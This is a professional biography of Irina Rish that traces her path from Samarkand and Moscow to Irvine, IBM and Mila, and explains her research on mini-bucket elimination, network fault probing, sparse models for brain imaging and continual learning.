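# Irina Rish: A Professional Biography

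## From Moscow to a doctorate at Irvine, 1983 to 1999

Irina Rish is a computer scientist who works on machine learning and its links with neuroscience. She did her doctorate at the University of California, Irvine, on making automated reasoning efficient, and then spent twenty years at IBM. Since 2019 she has been at Université de Montréal and at Mila, the Quebec AI institute. She holds the federal Canada Excellence Research Chair in Autonomous AI.

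### Samarkand, Moscow and Irvine

Rish went to school in Samarkand, in Soviet Uzbekistan. Her brother Dimitri, a mathematician 15 years older whom she calls her role model, gave her logic puzzles when she was small and taught her to program when she was 14. She followed him into the Soviet mathematics olympiads for students. She was also 14 when, in 1983, she came across a Russian translation of an English book, *Can Machines Think?*, as she told Jeff Heinrich (2020) in *AI: A Long and Winding Road*. She was competing in an olympiad at the time, and the book matched two questions she already had: which algorithms could solve hard problems, and how she could improve her own mind to do better at the next contest. Heinrich describes her career since then as a pursuit of both questions.

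She applied to Moscow State University to study applied mathematics. The oral entrance examination, which usually took 20 minutes, lasted three hours for her. The problems got harder until one stumped her, and the examiner gave her a C, too low for entry. Rish suspected discrimination at the time, and Heinrich lists ethnic discrimination in Russian academia among the obstacles Rish faced. She went instead to Moscow's Gubkin Institute, a university for the oil and gas industry with a strong mathematics staff, where she earned a master's degree in applied mathematics in 1991. Her master's thesis was already on AI, and she gives its title as "A rule-based expert system for geophysical applications" in the curriculum vitae in her doctoral dissertation, *Efficient Reasoning in Graphical Models* (1999).

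The collapse of the Soviet Union allowed Rish to apply to universities abroad. Several in the United States accepted her, and she chose Irvine for the range of its AI research. Her first year was a shock, with a new language to get used to and an apartment to find, but she discovered that she loved teaching while working as a teaching assistant. She earned a master's degree in computer science in 1994 and a doctorate in 1999. Her adviser, Rina Dechter, co-authored most of her work from these years.

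### Graphical models and the cost of exact answers

Dechter and Rish worked on automated reasoning, in which a program draws conclusions from stored knowledge. They stored the knowledge in graphical models, which are networks whose nodes are variables and whose links show which variables depend directly on each other. If the dependencies are strict rules, the model is a constraint network. For example, the problem of colouring a map so that neighbouring countries differ can be represented with a variable for each country and a link between each pair that shares a border. A model with probabilistic dependencies is called a Bayesian (or belief) network.

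One of Rish's examples is a small network for lung disease. Smoking and a recent visit to Asia affect the chances of several illnesses, and the illnesses affect the X-ray and the patient's breathing. Every node has a table with the probability of each of its values, given the values of its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. The probability of one complete state of the network is the product of one entry from each table:

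P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Probabilistic inference uses the values of observed variables to compute either the probabilities of the unobserved variables' values or their most probable values. A doctor might want the probability of lung cancer in a patient who is short of breath but has a normal X-ray, or the most probable state of everything unobserved, which researchers call the most probable explanation. Thirty yes-or-no variables have about a billion possible combinations of values. Both problems are NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network.

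Variable elimination avoids listing the states by removing one variable at a time. Dechter had brought many such algorithms into one framework, bucket elimination, in 1996. The user orders the variables, gives each a bucket, and places every table in the bucket of the last variable it includes. Working from the last bucket to the first, the program multiplies the tables in each bucket and sums over that bucket's variable (or takes the maximum, to find the most probable explanation). The resulting table no longer includes that variable and goes into the bucket of its last remaining variable.

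How much computation this takes depends on the order in which the variables are eliminated. One network in the dissertation has five variables and the tables P(a), P(b | a), P(c | a), P(d | a, b) and P(e | b, c). Eliminating B first requires multiplying the three tables that include it. Their product involves all five variables, and removing B leaves a new table over four. If E is eliminated first, followed by D, C and B, no new table covers more than two variables.

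Four and two are the induced widths of the two orders. A user can find an order's induced width without running the program by first linking any two parents of the same node, then going through the variables in the order of elimination, counting each one's neighbours not yet eliminated and linking them to each other. The highest count is the induced width for that order, and the lowest that any order achieves is the induced width of the network. With n variables of at most d values each, the time and memory for exact inference grow as n × d^(w+1), where w is the induced width. Finding the best order is NP-hard, though rules of thumb do well. The induced width lets a user tell from the graph alone whether an exact calculation will fit in memory.

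### A dissertation in three parts

Throughout her dissertation, Rish aimed to reduce the induced width. Mini-bucket elimination, her approximate method, takes up one of the dissertation's three main parts.

She began with logical satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a set of either-or statements can all be true. In 1960 Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam had proposed a form of variable elimination for it. For example, "A or B" and "not A or C" together imply "B or C", which no longer contains A. Two years later Davis, George Logemann and Donald Loveland replaced that step because the inferred statements could fill the memory. They used backtracking search, which tries out values and backs up from dead ends. Most later researchers used the search version. Rish and Dechter revived the 1960 algorithm as "directional resolution" and showed that the computation it needs is exponential in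 the induced width, which may be far below the number of variables.

Directional resolution was impractical on random formulas. With 150 variables, their induced width ran from 107 to 122. It was several orders of magnitude faster than backtracking on formulas made of small clusters in a chain or tree. Such structure occurs in practice, for instance when an operator schedules power generators hour by hour and each hour constrains only the next few. Rish also built hybrids of the two methods. One infers a limited number of short statements and then searches. Another tries out values only for the variables with many neighbours and eliminates the rest. On some problems the hybrids were faster than either method alone.

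The middle part concerns causal independence. A full table for a burglar alarm with ten possible causes would need 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of causes. If each cause acts through its own mechanism, as a burglar and an earthquake do, ten numbers are enough. Rish used this to break a node with many parents into a tree of small groups, none with more than three variables. In networks without loops, where a node and its parents may form a group of any size m, the effective induced width falls from m to 2. The decomposition works for computing probabilities and for choosing the best decision. She also showed that in general it does not work for finding the most probable explanation, the problem on which she tested her approximate method.

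### Mini-bucket elimination, step by step

Some networks stay too wide for any exact method. For these one can give up the exact answer and compute bounds on it. In 1997 Dechter and Rish, in *A Scheme for Approximating Probabilistic Inference*, set out such a method for probabilistic inference, and Dechter published a more general paper on it alone in the same year. The user fixes a limit, i, on the number of variables that any single calculation may involve. For the most probable explanation, the steps are these:

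1. Order the variables and put each table in the bucket of the last variable it mentions.
2. Work from the last bucket to the first. If the variable has an observed value, write that value into the tables and pass them down.
3. Otherwise, count the variables in the bucket's tables. If there are more than i, divide the tables among "mini-buckets" of at most i variables each.
4. In each mini-bucket separately, multiply the tables and take the maximum over the bucket's variable. Pass each new table down to the bucket of the last variable left in it.
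5. At the first variable, the maximum of what remains is an upper bound on the probability of the best assignment.
6. Now go from the first variable to the last, and give each the value that maximises the product of the tables in its bucket. This yields a complete assignment, and its probability is a lower bound.

The saving can be very large. A table over 20 binary variables has 1,048,576 entries, while two tables over 10 have 2,048 between them.

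The error comes from taking the maximum separately in each mini-bucket. For example, a bucket might hold two tables over one binary variable, f = (0.9, 0.2) and g = (0.3, 0.8). The products are 0.27 and 0.16, so the true maximum is 0.27. Splitting the tables into two mini-buckets gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, because the variable in effect takes its first value in one mini-bucket and its second value in the other, which no real state allows. The product of separate maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the product, so the result is always a valid upper bound, though possibly a loose one.

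In the five-variable network, a limit of three variables per mini-bucket divides B's bucket in two. P(e | b, c) goes into one mini-bucket, and P(d | a, b) and P(b | a) go into the other. The program then makes two tables over two variables each, instead of the single four-variable table that the exact method made.

Dechter and Rish (2003) published the method in its final form as *Mini-Buckets* in the *Journal of the ACM*, reporting work that Rish had done while completing her doctorate. The paper lowers the 1997 estimate of the running time from exponential in 2i to exponential in i, using a newer proof which they credit to J. Larrosa. Once i exceeds the induced width, no bucket needs splitting and the answer is exact. This suggests an "anytime" procedure that starts with a small i, compares the two bounds, and repeats with a larger i until they are close enough or time runs out.

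To compute the probability of a single variable, the program sums over one mini-bucket and takes the maximum over the others, which gives a tighter bound than summing over all of them. But the bound applies to the joint probability of the hypothesis and the evidence. To get the probability of a disease given the symptoms, one must divide by the probability of the symptoms, which may be just as hard to compute. All of the article's tests are on the most probable explanation.

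### Tests on medical networks

In chapter 4 of the dissertation, Rish tested the method on random networks, medical diagnosis networks and error-correcting codes. The journal article gives the results. On 200 sparse random networks of 60 variables, with i = 8, the best assignment was on average 1.9 times as probable as the one the method found, and the method ran about 72 times faster than exact elimination. It did poorly on denser networks with 100 variables and 200 links. At i = 20, after nine minutes on each network, the upper bound was still about 100 times the lower bound.

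The medical networks came from a patient-simulation system, with diseases and findings as nodes. The network cpcs360b has 360 nodes, 729 links and an induced width of 20; cpcs422b has 422 nodes, 867 links and an induced width of 23. With no observations entered, Dechter and Rish obtained these figures:

| Network | Method | Time (seconds) | Upper bound ÷ true maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| cpcs360b | exact | 115.8 | 1 |
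| cpcs360b | mini-bucket, i = 1 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| cpcs360b | mini-bucket, i = 11 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| cpcs360b | mini-bucket, i = 19 | 30.4 | 1.0 |
| cpcs422b | exact | 1,697.6 | 1 |
| cpcs422b | mini-bucket, i = 11 | 7.8 | 1.17 |
| cpcs422b | mini-bucket, i = 18 | 34.6 | 1.01 |
| cpcs422b | mini-bucket, i = 20 | 98.8 | 1.40 |
| cpcs422b | mini-bucket, i = 21 | 156.1 | 1.00 |

In every one of these runs the assignment was already as probable as the true best, so the extra time only went into proving it. The upper bound does not shrink steadily and jumps at i = 20, because a different limit can divide the buckets very differently. The label "i = 1" is a little misleading, because the program never split an individual table. Its largest calculation on cpcs360b therefore still covered 12 variables, compared with 21 for the exact method.

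A cruder method, which picked the best value for each variable in turn with no elimination beforehand, did as well on cpcs360b, but on cpcs422b it gave an assignment 41 times less probable than the best.

Observations made the problem harder, especially when they were unlikely. Dechter and Rish drew 1,000 sets of ten observations by simulating cpcs360b, which gives likely combinations, and 1,000 more by setting ten random nodes to "present", which mostly gives very unlikely ones. At i = 11 the ratio of upper to lower bound averaged 3.5 for the likely sets and about 24,000 for the random ones. At i = 17 the averages were 1.3 and 15, and the approximation took just under ten seconds, compared with about 41 for the exact method. Unlikely observations affected the assignments much less than the bounds. At i = 17 the assignments were on average practically as good as the best possible even for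 random observations, so a user with an unusual case would probably get a good answer, though the bounds would give little proof of it.

### Tests on error-correcting codes

An error-correcting code adds check bits to a message so that the receiver can repair damage from noise. Decoding is probabilistic inference, since the receiver looks for the most probable message given the received signal. In the 1990s researchers found that the decoder for turbo codes, the best codes of the day, amounted to iterative belief propagation. In belief propagation, an algorithm by Judea Pearl, neighbouring nodes in a network exchange messages about their probable values. The algorithm is exact on networks without loops, but engineers were running it repeatedly on networks full of loops, with excellent results. Rish, whose own subject was approximate inference, later told Heinrich how exciting she found this.

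In 1998 Rish, Kalev Kask and Dechter compared belief propagation with mini-bucket elimination in *Empirical Evaluation of Approximation Algorithms for Probabilistic Decoding*. Their structured codes computed each check bit from consecutive message bits, which keeps the induced width low. They simulated sending 1,000 messages of 25 bits each, using seven message bits to compute each check bit and an induced width of 12. At the lowest noise level, ten rounds of belief propagation got 0.6% of the bits wrong, mini-bucket elimination 0.08% and exact decoding 0.024%. With much more noise, the relative difference was small, with error rates of 6.5% for belief propagation and 5.9% for mini-bucket elimination. Mini-bucket elimination took 0.07 seconds and belief propagation 3.89, but these times are a poor guide to real decoders, in which belief propagation exploits the special form of the check bits.

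On random codes, by contrast, ten rounds of belief propagation beat mini-bucket elimination. These codes had induced widths between 30 and 45, and exact decoding ran out of memory. Rish and her colleagues had expected their method to do badly at that width but could not explain why belief propagation did so well. Belief propagation also did better on the larger of two Hamming codes, a classic family of short codes. On the smaller one, which had an induced width of only 3, mini-bucket elimination with i = 7 was exact.

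The defeat on random codes matters more for coding practice than the win on structured ones, because good codes tend to be long and hard to decode exactly. The structured codes were short and easy to decode exactly, and even then they had far more errors than the team's benchmark, a turbo code with 65,536 message bits.

### What others built on it

The method was later used mainly in search programs. In *Mini-Bucket Heuristics for Improved Search*, Kask and Dechter (1999) used the small tables to guide a search for the best assignment. Because each table gives an upper bound, the program can drop any partial assignment that cannot beat the best complete one so far. A loose bound only slows the search, which can still end with the exact answer. By 2002 Dechter, Kask and Robert Mateescu had extended mini-buckets to compute the probabilities of all variables at once, with results often comparable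 to those of iterative belief propagation. They had also proposed a related method that, like belief propagation, repeats its local calculations.

Rish told Heinrich that while she was a doctoral student at Irvine, she realised that machine learning interested her more than classical automated reasoning. In 1999 she turned down an assistant professorship at Washington University in St. Louis to join IBM Research.

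## IBM Research, 1999 to 2019: fault diagnosis, brain imaging and the books

Rish's choice of IBM over the professorship in St. Louis surprised Dechter. The professorship had attracted her, but she told Heinrich that after seven years in one environment it was time to try something very different. At IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center in New York State, people from physics, biology and AI came to her talks with questions, and she compared the place to a scientific conference that lasted all year. She stayed for twenty years, though by her account specialists like her usually spend only a few years in one industry job.

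She began in a machine learning group for distributed systems, moved to the computational biology centre, and spent her last few years at IBM in the AI department, as she recalled in a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 123 Irina Rish* (2021).

In an early project, Rish studied the naive Bayes classifier, which sorts items into classes by assuming that their features are independent of each other within each class. In *An empirical study of the naive Bayes classifier* (2001), she found by simulation that it works best when the features are either fully independent or exact functions of one another, and that the amount of information about the class lost by assuming independence best predicts its errors.

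### Choosing the next test

The distributed systems group worked on finding faults in computer networks. When a web page fails to load, the cause may be any of dozens of routers, servers and programs. Operators often relied on alarms from each device, but a device that is down may not send one, and some proprietary components have no alarm. The alternative was to send probes, test transactions such as a "ping" to a server or a query to a database. A probe fails if anything on its path is faulty.

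Rish first applied her doctoral method to the problem. In *Efficient fault diagnosis using probing*, Rish, Brodie and Ma (2002) built a Bayesian network with the components in one layer and the probes in another, so that diagnosis meant finding the most probable explanation of the probe results. Real probes are noisy because a lost packet can make one fail when every component is working, and a change of route can let one succeed despite a fault. To keep the probability tables small, the team assumed causal independence, as Rish had in her dissertation. They tested the simplest form of mini-bucket elimination on random networks with 15 components and 30 probes, and the diagnoses got worse only gradually as the noise increased.

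Most of the savings came from choosing the probes well. Operators usually ran a fixed set every 5 to 15 minutes, and the set had to be large enough to give every possible fault its own pattern of results. Rish, Brodie and colleagues (2005), in *Adaptive Diagnosis in Distributed Systems*, proposed active probing instead. The team included Sheng Ma, Natalia Odintsova, Alina Beygelzimer and Genady Grabarnik. In their scheme only a few probes run on a schedule, just enough to detect that something is wrong. Once one fails, the program works as follows:

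1. For every available probe, compute how much its result would be expected to reveal, given the results so far.
2. Run the probe with the highest figure.
3. Update the probability of each possible fault.
4. Repeat until no probe can reveal anything more.

The figure in step 1 is the information gain. If X is the state of the system and T the result of a probe, it is

I(X; T) = H(X) − H(X | T)

Here H(X) is the entropy of X, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and H(X | T) is the average uncertainty that remains after the probe. If the probes are free of noise, the gain depends only on q, the probability that the probe will fail:

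gain = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

This reaches its maximum of one bit when q is one half. So when there is known to be a single fault and all the suspects are equally likely, the best probe is the one that covers closest to half of them.

The team's small test system shows the rule at work. It has a router and three servers, for web pages, applications and the database. Each server can fail in its hardware or its software, which makes seven possible causes. The main probe opens a web page that calls on all of them. As an illustration, suppose that this probe has just failed, that there is exactly one fault, and that the seven causes are equally likely. The gains are then:

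| Probe | Possible causes it covers | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Main web probe | all seven | 0 |
| Application probe | application server (both), database server (both), router | 0.863 |
| Database probe | database server (both), router | 0.985 |
| Ping to any one of the three servers | that server's hardware, router | 0.863 |
| Ping to the router | router | 0.592 |

The database probe covers three of the seven possible causes and runs first. If it fails, a ping to the router and, if necessary, one to the database server identify the cause. If it succeeds, four possible causes remain. The application probe narrows these to two, and one ping then distinguishes between them. At most three further probes find the fault, and no scheme could guarantee fewer, since two yes-or-no results can distinguish only four cases. In a demonstration with a failed database program, the team's prototype,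 RAIL, followed the first sequence, running the database probe and then pinging the router and the database server.

Rish and her colleagues also applied active probing to several real networks that supported e-business services. In one, with 34 components and 29 probes, the smallest fixed set that could identify any single fault had 24 probes, while active probing needed 7.5 on average and never more than 16. In most of the real applications, active probing used 60 to 75% fewer probes than a fixed set; the exception was a small testbed. The researchers calculated these averages by working through every possible single fault on a map of which probe depends on which component, giving each fault equal weight. In a live network some faults are more common than others, so the saving could be larger or smaller.

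The method assumes one fault at a time in a system that does not change during the diagnosis. If several components are down, it finds one of them at best. Rish and colleagues therefore added an algorithm that tracks failures and repairs one after another. On simulated networks of 50 components with a tenth of them down on average, its better version had less than a third of the error rate of single-fault probing. The algorithm still needs enough time between changes to finish each diagnosis. A fault can also hide the state of other components. When the router is down, for example, no probe can reach the servers behind it, so no algorithm can work out their state.

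The 2005 report also explained a puzzling result from the earlier experiments. Approximate diagnoses had suddenly become almost always exact once the probability of the best diagnosis, taken jointly with the probe results, passed a threshold between 2 and 3 in a million. For the crudest method, which picks a value for each variable in turn, the team derived a threshold of 2.46 in a million. In practice they often didn't need to approximate, because most of their real networks had an induced width of only 6 to 8, low enough for exact inference.

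### Sparse regression

In the computational biology centre, Rish again had to pick a few informative measurements out of many, this time from brain scans. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. A scan covers tens of thousands of voxels, but a study may have only a few dozen participants.

Suppose that a researcher wants to predict an outcome yᵢ for each person i, such as the severity of a symptom, from measurements xᵢⱼ. Ordinary linear regression gives each measurement j a weight wⱼ and chooses the weights that make the squared errors as small as possible. If there are more measurements than people, it usually has infinitely many solutions that fit the data perfectly, noise included, and most of them predict badly for anyone new. Sparse regression adds a penalty on the size of the weights. In its best-known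 form, the lasso, it chooses the weights that minimise

½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ xᵢⱼwⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

The first term measures the error and the second is the penalty. The researcher sets λ, and a higher value leaves fewer measurements in the model.

The absolute value in the penalty sets some weights to exactly zero. Take two uncorrelated measurements, scaled so that ordinary regression would give them weights of 0.9 and 0.3, and let λ be 0.5. The lasso subtracts 0.5 from each and stops at zero, which leaves 0.4 and 0. A penalty of ½λ Σⱼ wⱼ² would shrink the weights to 0.6 and 0.2 and keep both measurements. Searching directly for the smallest adequate set of variables is NP-hard. The penalty replaces that search with a convex problem, in which any local minimum is also the best solution overall, as the abstract of a 2010 workshop, *Practical Application of Sparse Modeling*, explains. The abstract also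 emphasises that scientists often want to understand which few variables matter, as well as predict accurately.

### Schizophrenia as a disorder of connections

Rish did this work mainly with Guillermo Cecchi, a colleague at the computational biology centre. With a group of French neuroscientists and psychiatrists, they asked whether schizophrenia shows up in the activity of particular brain areas or in the connections between them. Rish, Cecchi and colleagues (2013), in *Schizophrenia as a Network Disease*, scanned 15 patients who heard voices every day despite treatment. They excluded four because of problems with the scans and compared the other 11 with 11 healthy people of similar age and sex. Everyone lay in the scanner for two 14-minute runs, listening to sentences in French and in foreign languages, with periods of silence. The two runs produced more than 40 million numbers per person.

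For a local view of these data, the team computed how strongly each voxel responded to the sentences. For a network view, they computed the correlation between the signals of pairs of voxels over time, linked every pair with a correlation above 0.7, and counted each voxel's links. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that about 1,000 voxels differed between patients and controls in their number of links, while at most seven differed in their response to the sentences. The patients had fewer long-distance links, especially between the two halves of the brain. When the team averaged the signals over ten regions known from earlier research, or over 600 regions found by an algorithm, the differences were no longer significant.

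They then tested whether a program could recognise a patient it had not seen before. They trained it on 21 people, tested it on both runs of the person left out, and repeated this for everyone. Each time, they chose the variables again from the training data alone. Choosing them from the full data set would have given misleadingly good results, such as 95% accuracy for a naive Bayes classifier with 100 voxels.

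The best accuracy was 93%, compared with 50% for guessing. A support vector machine, a standard method that separates two groups by the widest possible gap, achieved this using only about a dozen correlations. The team had ranked 200,000 randomly chosen correlations by how clearly they separated the groups in the training data. Using the voxels' responses to the sentences gave an accuracy of about 70% or less.

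Rish and Cecchi's group also tried a classifier that joined sparse modelling to the graphical models of her doctorate. It learns one network for the patients and another for the controls, then assigns a new scan to the group whose network makes that scan more probable. For each group it looks for the matrix C that maximises

log det C − trace(SC) − λ Σᵢⱼ |Cᵢⱼ|

S holds the covariances observed between the variables, and C is an estimate of the inverse of the true covariance matrix. A zero in C means that two variables have no direct link in the network, so the penalty removes links just as the lasso removes measurements. This classifier reached 86% with the link counts of 100 voxels. It did better than the other two methods on link counts, but the support vector machine did better on correlations.

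An accuracy of 93% means about three mistakes in 44 runs, and those runs came from only 22 people. It was also the best result from many combinations of classifier, type of variable and number of variables, so accuracy on new patients would probably be lower. All the patients were taking antipsychotic drugs, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the illness from those of its treatment. Rish and colleagues cautioned that patients with such persistent hallucinations do not represent everyone with schizophrenia, and that a dependable diagnostic model might require many studies. They also accepted that local changes too small for the scanner to detect could add up to the differences they saw in the network. The evidence is stronger for the narrower conclusion that, in these scans, the connections held much more information about the illness than the local responses did.

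### The books

Rish wrote one book and edited three while at IBM, all on sparse models or brain imaging. She wrote *Sparse Modeling* (Rish and Grabarnik, 2015), a monograph published by CRC Press, with Grabarnik, her colleague from the active probing project. It begins with the problem of recovering a signal with few non-zero parts from a limited number of measurements, and gives the theory of when this is possible, then the algorithms. Later chapters extend the lasso to grouped variables and other measures of error, and cover sparse graphical models and dictionary learning, which represents each piece of data as a combination of a few learned patterns. The 254-page book includes an appendix on background mathematics. Francis Bach, a machine learning researcher at INRIA and the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, recommended it for a first-year graduate course.

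Rish edited the collection *Practical Applications of Sparse Modeling* (MIT Press, 2014) with Cecchi, Aurélie Lozano and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil. Its chapters cover applications in neuroscience, computational biology and computer vision, and difficulties that arise in applying sparse modeling to real data.

Springer published the other two volumes, both titled *Machine Learning and Interpretation in Neuroimaging*. They came out of a series of workshops on machine learning and brain imaging, held alongside the NIPS machine learning conference. Rish edited the 2012 volume, from the 2011 workshop in Spain, with Georg Langs, Moritz Grosse-Wentrup and Brian Murphy. Its topics include decoding mental states from scans and mapping connections in the brain. She edited the 2016 volume, from the 2014 workshop in Montreal, with Langs, Murphy, Cecchi, Leila Wehbe and Kai-min Kevin Chang. It contains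 ten papers chosen from 17 submissions, plus the three best papers from the previous year. Its sections include speech, clinical uses, and cause and effect in data recorded over time.

### From brain data to brain-inspired AI

In her last years at IBM, Rish, who had been using AI to study the brain, began looking for ideas in neuroscience that could improve AI. She did this in the AI department, on a joint project with MIT, and credited the change to long discussions with her neuroscience colleagues. They wanted to know which features of the brain any intelligent system would need, though none of them thought that AI had to copy the brain. She told Brain Inspired that this work was much less well defined than analysing brain data, and compared it to looking for a black cat in a dark room without knowing whether the cat was there.

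Rish worked on a simple model inspired by the growth of new neurons in adult brains. Animal studies suggest that more of these neurons survive when the surroundings keep changing, and the model grows in a similar way. This work was a forerunner of her later research on continual learning.

She also worked on an alternative to backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, and published a version with colleagues in 2019. A network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights and applies a simple non-linear function. Backpropagation compares the output with the right answer, then must work backwards one layer at a time to find how each weight contributed to the error. This multiplies many factors together, so in a deep network the result can shrink almost to nothing or grow out of control. Twenty factors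 of 0.5, for example, multiply to about one millionth. There is also little evidence that the brain learns this way.

The alternative treats the output of each layer, its activations, as extra unknowns, called auxiliary variables. In a typical version, training minimises

error(y, a_L) + μ Σₗ ‖aₗ − f(Wₗaₗ₋₁)‖²

where y is the right answer, Wₗ and aₗ are the weights and activations of layer l, L is the last layer, a₀ is the input and f is the non-linear function. The second term penalises any mismatch between a layer's activations and what its weights would produce from the layer before. The program alternates between two steps. It first holds the weights fixed and adjusts the activations, then holds the activations fixed and adjusts the weights. In the second step each layer is a separate small problem, so a computer can solve them all at once, with no long chain of factors to vanish or explode.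 Because the activations need not match exactly, they also behave a little more like real neurons, which are noisy.

Rish traced the idea to the doctoral thesis of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and said that work from 2014 had prompted her group to take it up. In 2021 she said the method had had some success on fully connected networks, on recurrent networks, which process sequences, and on simple convolutional networks, which process images. It did not generally match backpropagation on standard benchmarks and architectures, and her group tried hard but failed to beat backpropagation on residual networks, a widely used deep design. Alternating between two sets of unknowns can also make it harder for training to settle on a good solution. She suspected that an alternative would need different architectures because researchers had tuned the popular ones to suit backpropagation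 for so long, but she called this a hypothesis.

IBM gave Rish a Research Accomplishment Award in 2009 and an Outstanding Technical Achievement Award in 2017, according to her group's website, Autonomous AI Lab. In 2018 she received two more awards, one for Eminence and Excellence and one for Outstanding Innovation. She holds 64 patents.

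## The move to Montreal and the research chair, 2018 to 2022

Rish's move to Montreal began at a conference in 2018, where she ran into Joëlle Pineau, a Mila researcher who taught at McGill University and headed Facebook's AI lab in Montreal. Pineau told her that Mila had an opening for a Canada Excellence Research Chair (CERC), a federal research post, and encouraged her to apply. Rish told Heinrich that she had always loved teaching and that a university position made sense after so many years in industry.

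Rish joined Université de Montréal as an associate professor and Mila as a core faculty member in October 2019. The research organisation CIFAR appointed her a Canada CIFAR AI Chair that year and renewed the appointment in 2024, according to its profile page on her. The chair is a post under Canada's national AI strategy.

Rish began teaching in January 2020, and the Covid-19 pandemic closed Mila during that first term. She helped Mila's scientific director, Yoshua Bengio, and his team develop Covi, a contact-tracing app that used machine learning to estimate each user's risk. The Canadian government chose a simpler app, and in July *COVI White Paper* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2020) announced that the team would not release Covi to the public.

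### The chair in Autonomous AI

The government announced Rish's chair on 10 September 2020. The federal grant is less than a third of the $34 million the university cited for the chair. Heinrich lists $10 million from the federal government, $4.4 million from the university and $20 million from other sources, or $34.4 million in all. The Government of Canada (2020) put the non-federal share at "nearly $25 million", which fits Heinrich's $24.4 million.

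These chairs last seven years and are not renewable, according to the French version of the Government of Canada's announcement, *Le gouvernement du Canada recrute une chercheure de renommée mondiale* (2020). Rish's grant therefore runs from 2020 to 2027. Host institutions must match the $10 million. The university's own $4.4 million falls short of that, so outside contributions presumably made up the rest.

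Rish said she wanted "broad and robust" AI in place of "today's narrow and brittle" systems. By broad she meant a system that keeps learning new tasks throughout its life, as people do, and by robust, one that still works when its surroundings or tasks change. She planned a research centre that would connect AI with biology, neuroscience and psychology, continuing the brain-inspired work of her last years at IBM.

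### Catastrophic forgetting

A broad system has to learn one thing after another, which neural networks do badly. A network stores everything it has learned in the same set of weights. Each training step on a new task changes those weights to reduce the error on that task, regardless of the effect on earlier ones. This often causes catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier abilities. Forgetting in human and animal brains seems to be much more gradual, as Rish told Davidson in *Irina Rish wants to solve one of AI's biggest challenges* (2021).

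Freezing the weights would prevent forgetting, but the network couldn't learn anything new. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability, which preserves old knowledge, and plasticity, which lets a network adapt quickly. Continual learning aims for both. One use Rish had in mind was brain imaging, where a model that detects schizophrenia or addiction from scans could carry over what it had learned at one hospital to patients at another.

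While still at IBM, Rish had worked on a method for this with Matthew Riemer and others. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) starts from the gradient, the list of rates at which a network's error on an example would change with each weight. The dot product of the gradients for two examples, gᵢ · gⱼ, is found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. If it is positive, learning one example also reduces the error on the other, which the team called transfer. If it is negative, learning one example undoes some of what the network learned from the other, which is interference.

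Suppose a network has two weights, and the gradients are (2, 1) for a new example and (1, −3) for an old one. The dot product is 2 − 3 = −1, so a small training step on the new example raises the error on the old one. If the old example's gradient were (1, 1), the dot product would be 3, and the same step would lower the error on both.

Riemer and colleagues wanted training to make such helpful pairs more common, including for examples the network had yet to see. For pairs of examples, they aimed to minimise

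Lᵢ + Lⱼ − α(gᵢ · gⱼ)

where Lᵢ and Lⱼ are the errors on the two examples and α sets how much the agreement between gradients counts. Minimising this directly is expensive, because it requires second derivatives. Their algorithm, Meta-Experience Replay, approximates it as follows:

1. Keep a small memory of past examples, chosen so that every example seen so far has the same chance of being in it.
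2. When a new example arrives, make several batches, each combining it with a few random examples from the memory.
3. Train on the examples in each batch one at a time.
4. Move the weights only a set fraction of the way from where they started to where this training took them.
5. Give the new example its chance of entering the memory, and go on to the next.

Steps 3 and 4 come from Reptile, an existing algorithm for learning how to learn. Training on one example at a time and then moving the weights part of the way towards the result favours weights at which the gradients of different examples point in similar directions.

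### How well it remembered

The team tested the method on sequences of image-recognition tasks. In two of the tests, the network learned 20 versions of a handwritten-digit task, with 1,000 examples of each. Each version rotated the digits by a different angle or shuffled their pixels differently. A harder test, Omniglot, had 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, with one alphabet per task. The table gives the average accuracy over all tasks at the end of training. The main competing method, GEM, also stores examples and alters each training step to avoid conflicting with them.

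| Test | Examples in memory | Plain training (no memory) | GEM | Meta-Experience Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 5,120 | 53.4% | 87.6% | 89.6% |
| Rotated digits | 200 | 53.4% | 67.4% | 77.4% |
| Shuffled pixels | 5,120 | 55.4% | 83.0% | 85.5% |
| Shuffled pixels | 200 | 55.4% | 55.4% | 73.5% |
| Omniglot | 5,120 | 4.4% | 18.0% | 75.2% |

With a large memory the new method was only slightly better than GEM on the digits, but its lead grew as the memory shrank. GEM trailed far behind on Omniglot mostly because it had hardly learned the characters, rather than because it forgot them. It averaged only 3.9% on each alphabet immediately after training on it.

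Part of the improvement came from the memory itself. Replaying stored examples, without the steps borrowed from Reptile, already did better than GEM, though the two were about equal once the team gave them the same kind of memory. Adding those steps improved the results further, especially with small memories. On the shuffled digits, the average dot product between the gradients of new and old examples was −0.57 with replay alone and +0.04 with the full method, so under the full method, learning a new example on average slightly helped with old ones instead of doing harm.

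In Catcher, a simple video game, the player moves a racket to catch falling pellets, and the researchers made the pellets fall faster in five stages. A standard game-playing network with replay forgot how to catch the slow pellets, but with the new method it forgot little or nothing. The test problems were all small, and the method needs stored examples, which may be impractical for very large data sets. Other researchers continued in the same direction, and *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a later method, La-MAML, that adjusts the learning rate of each weight separately.

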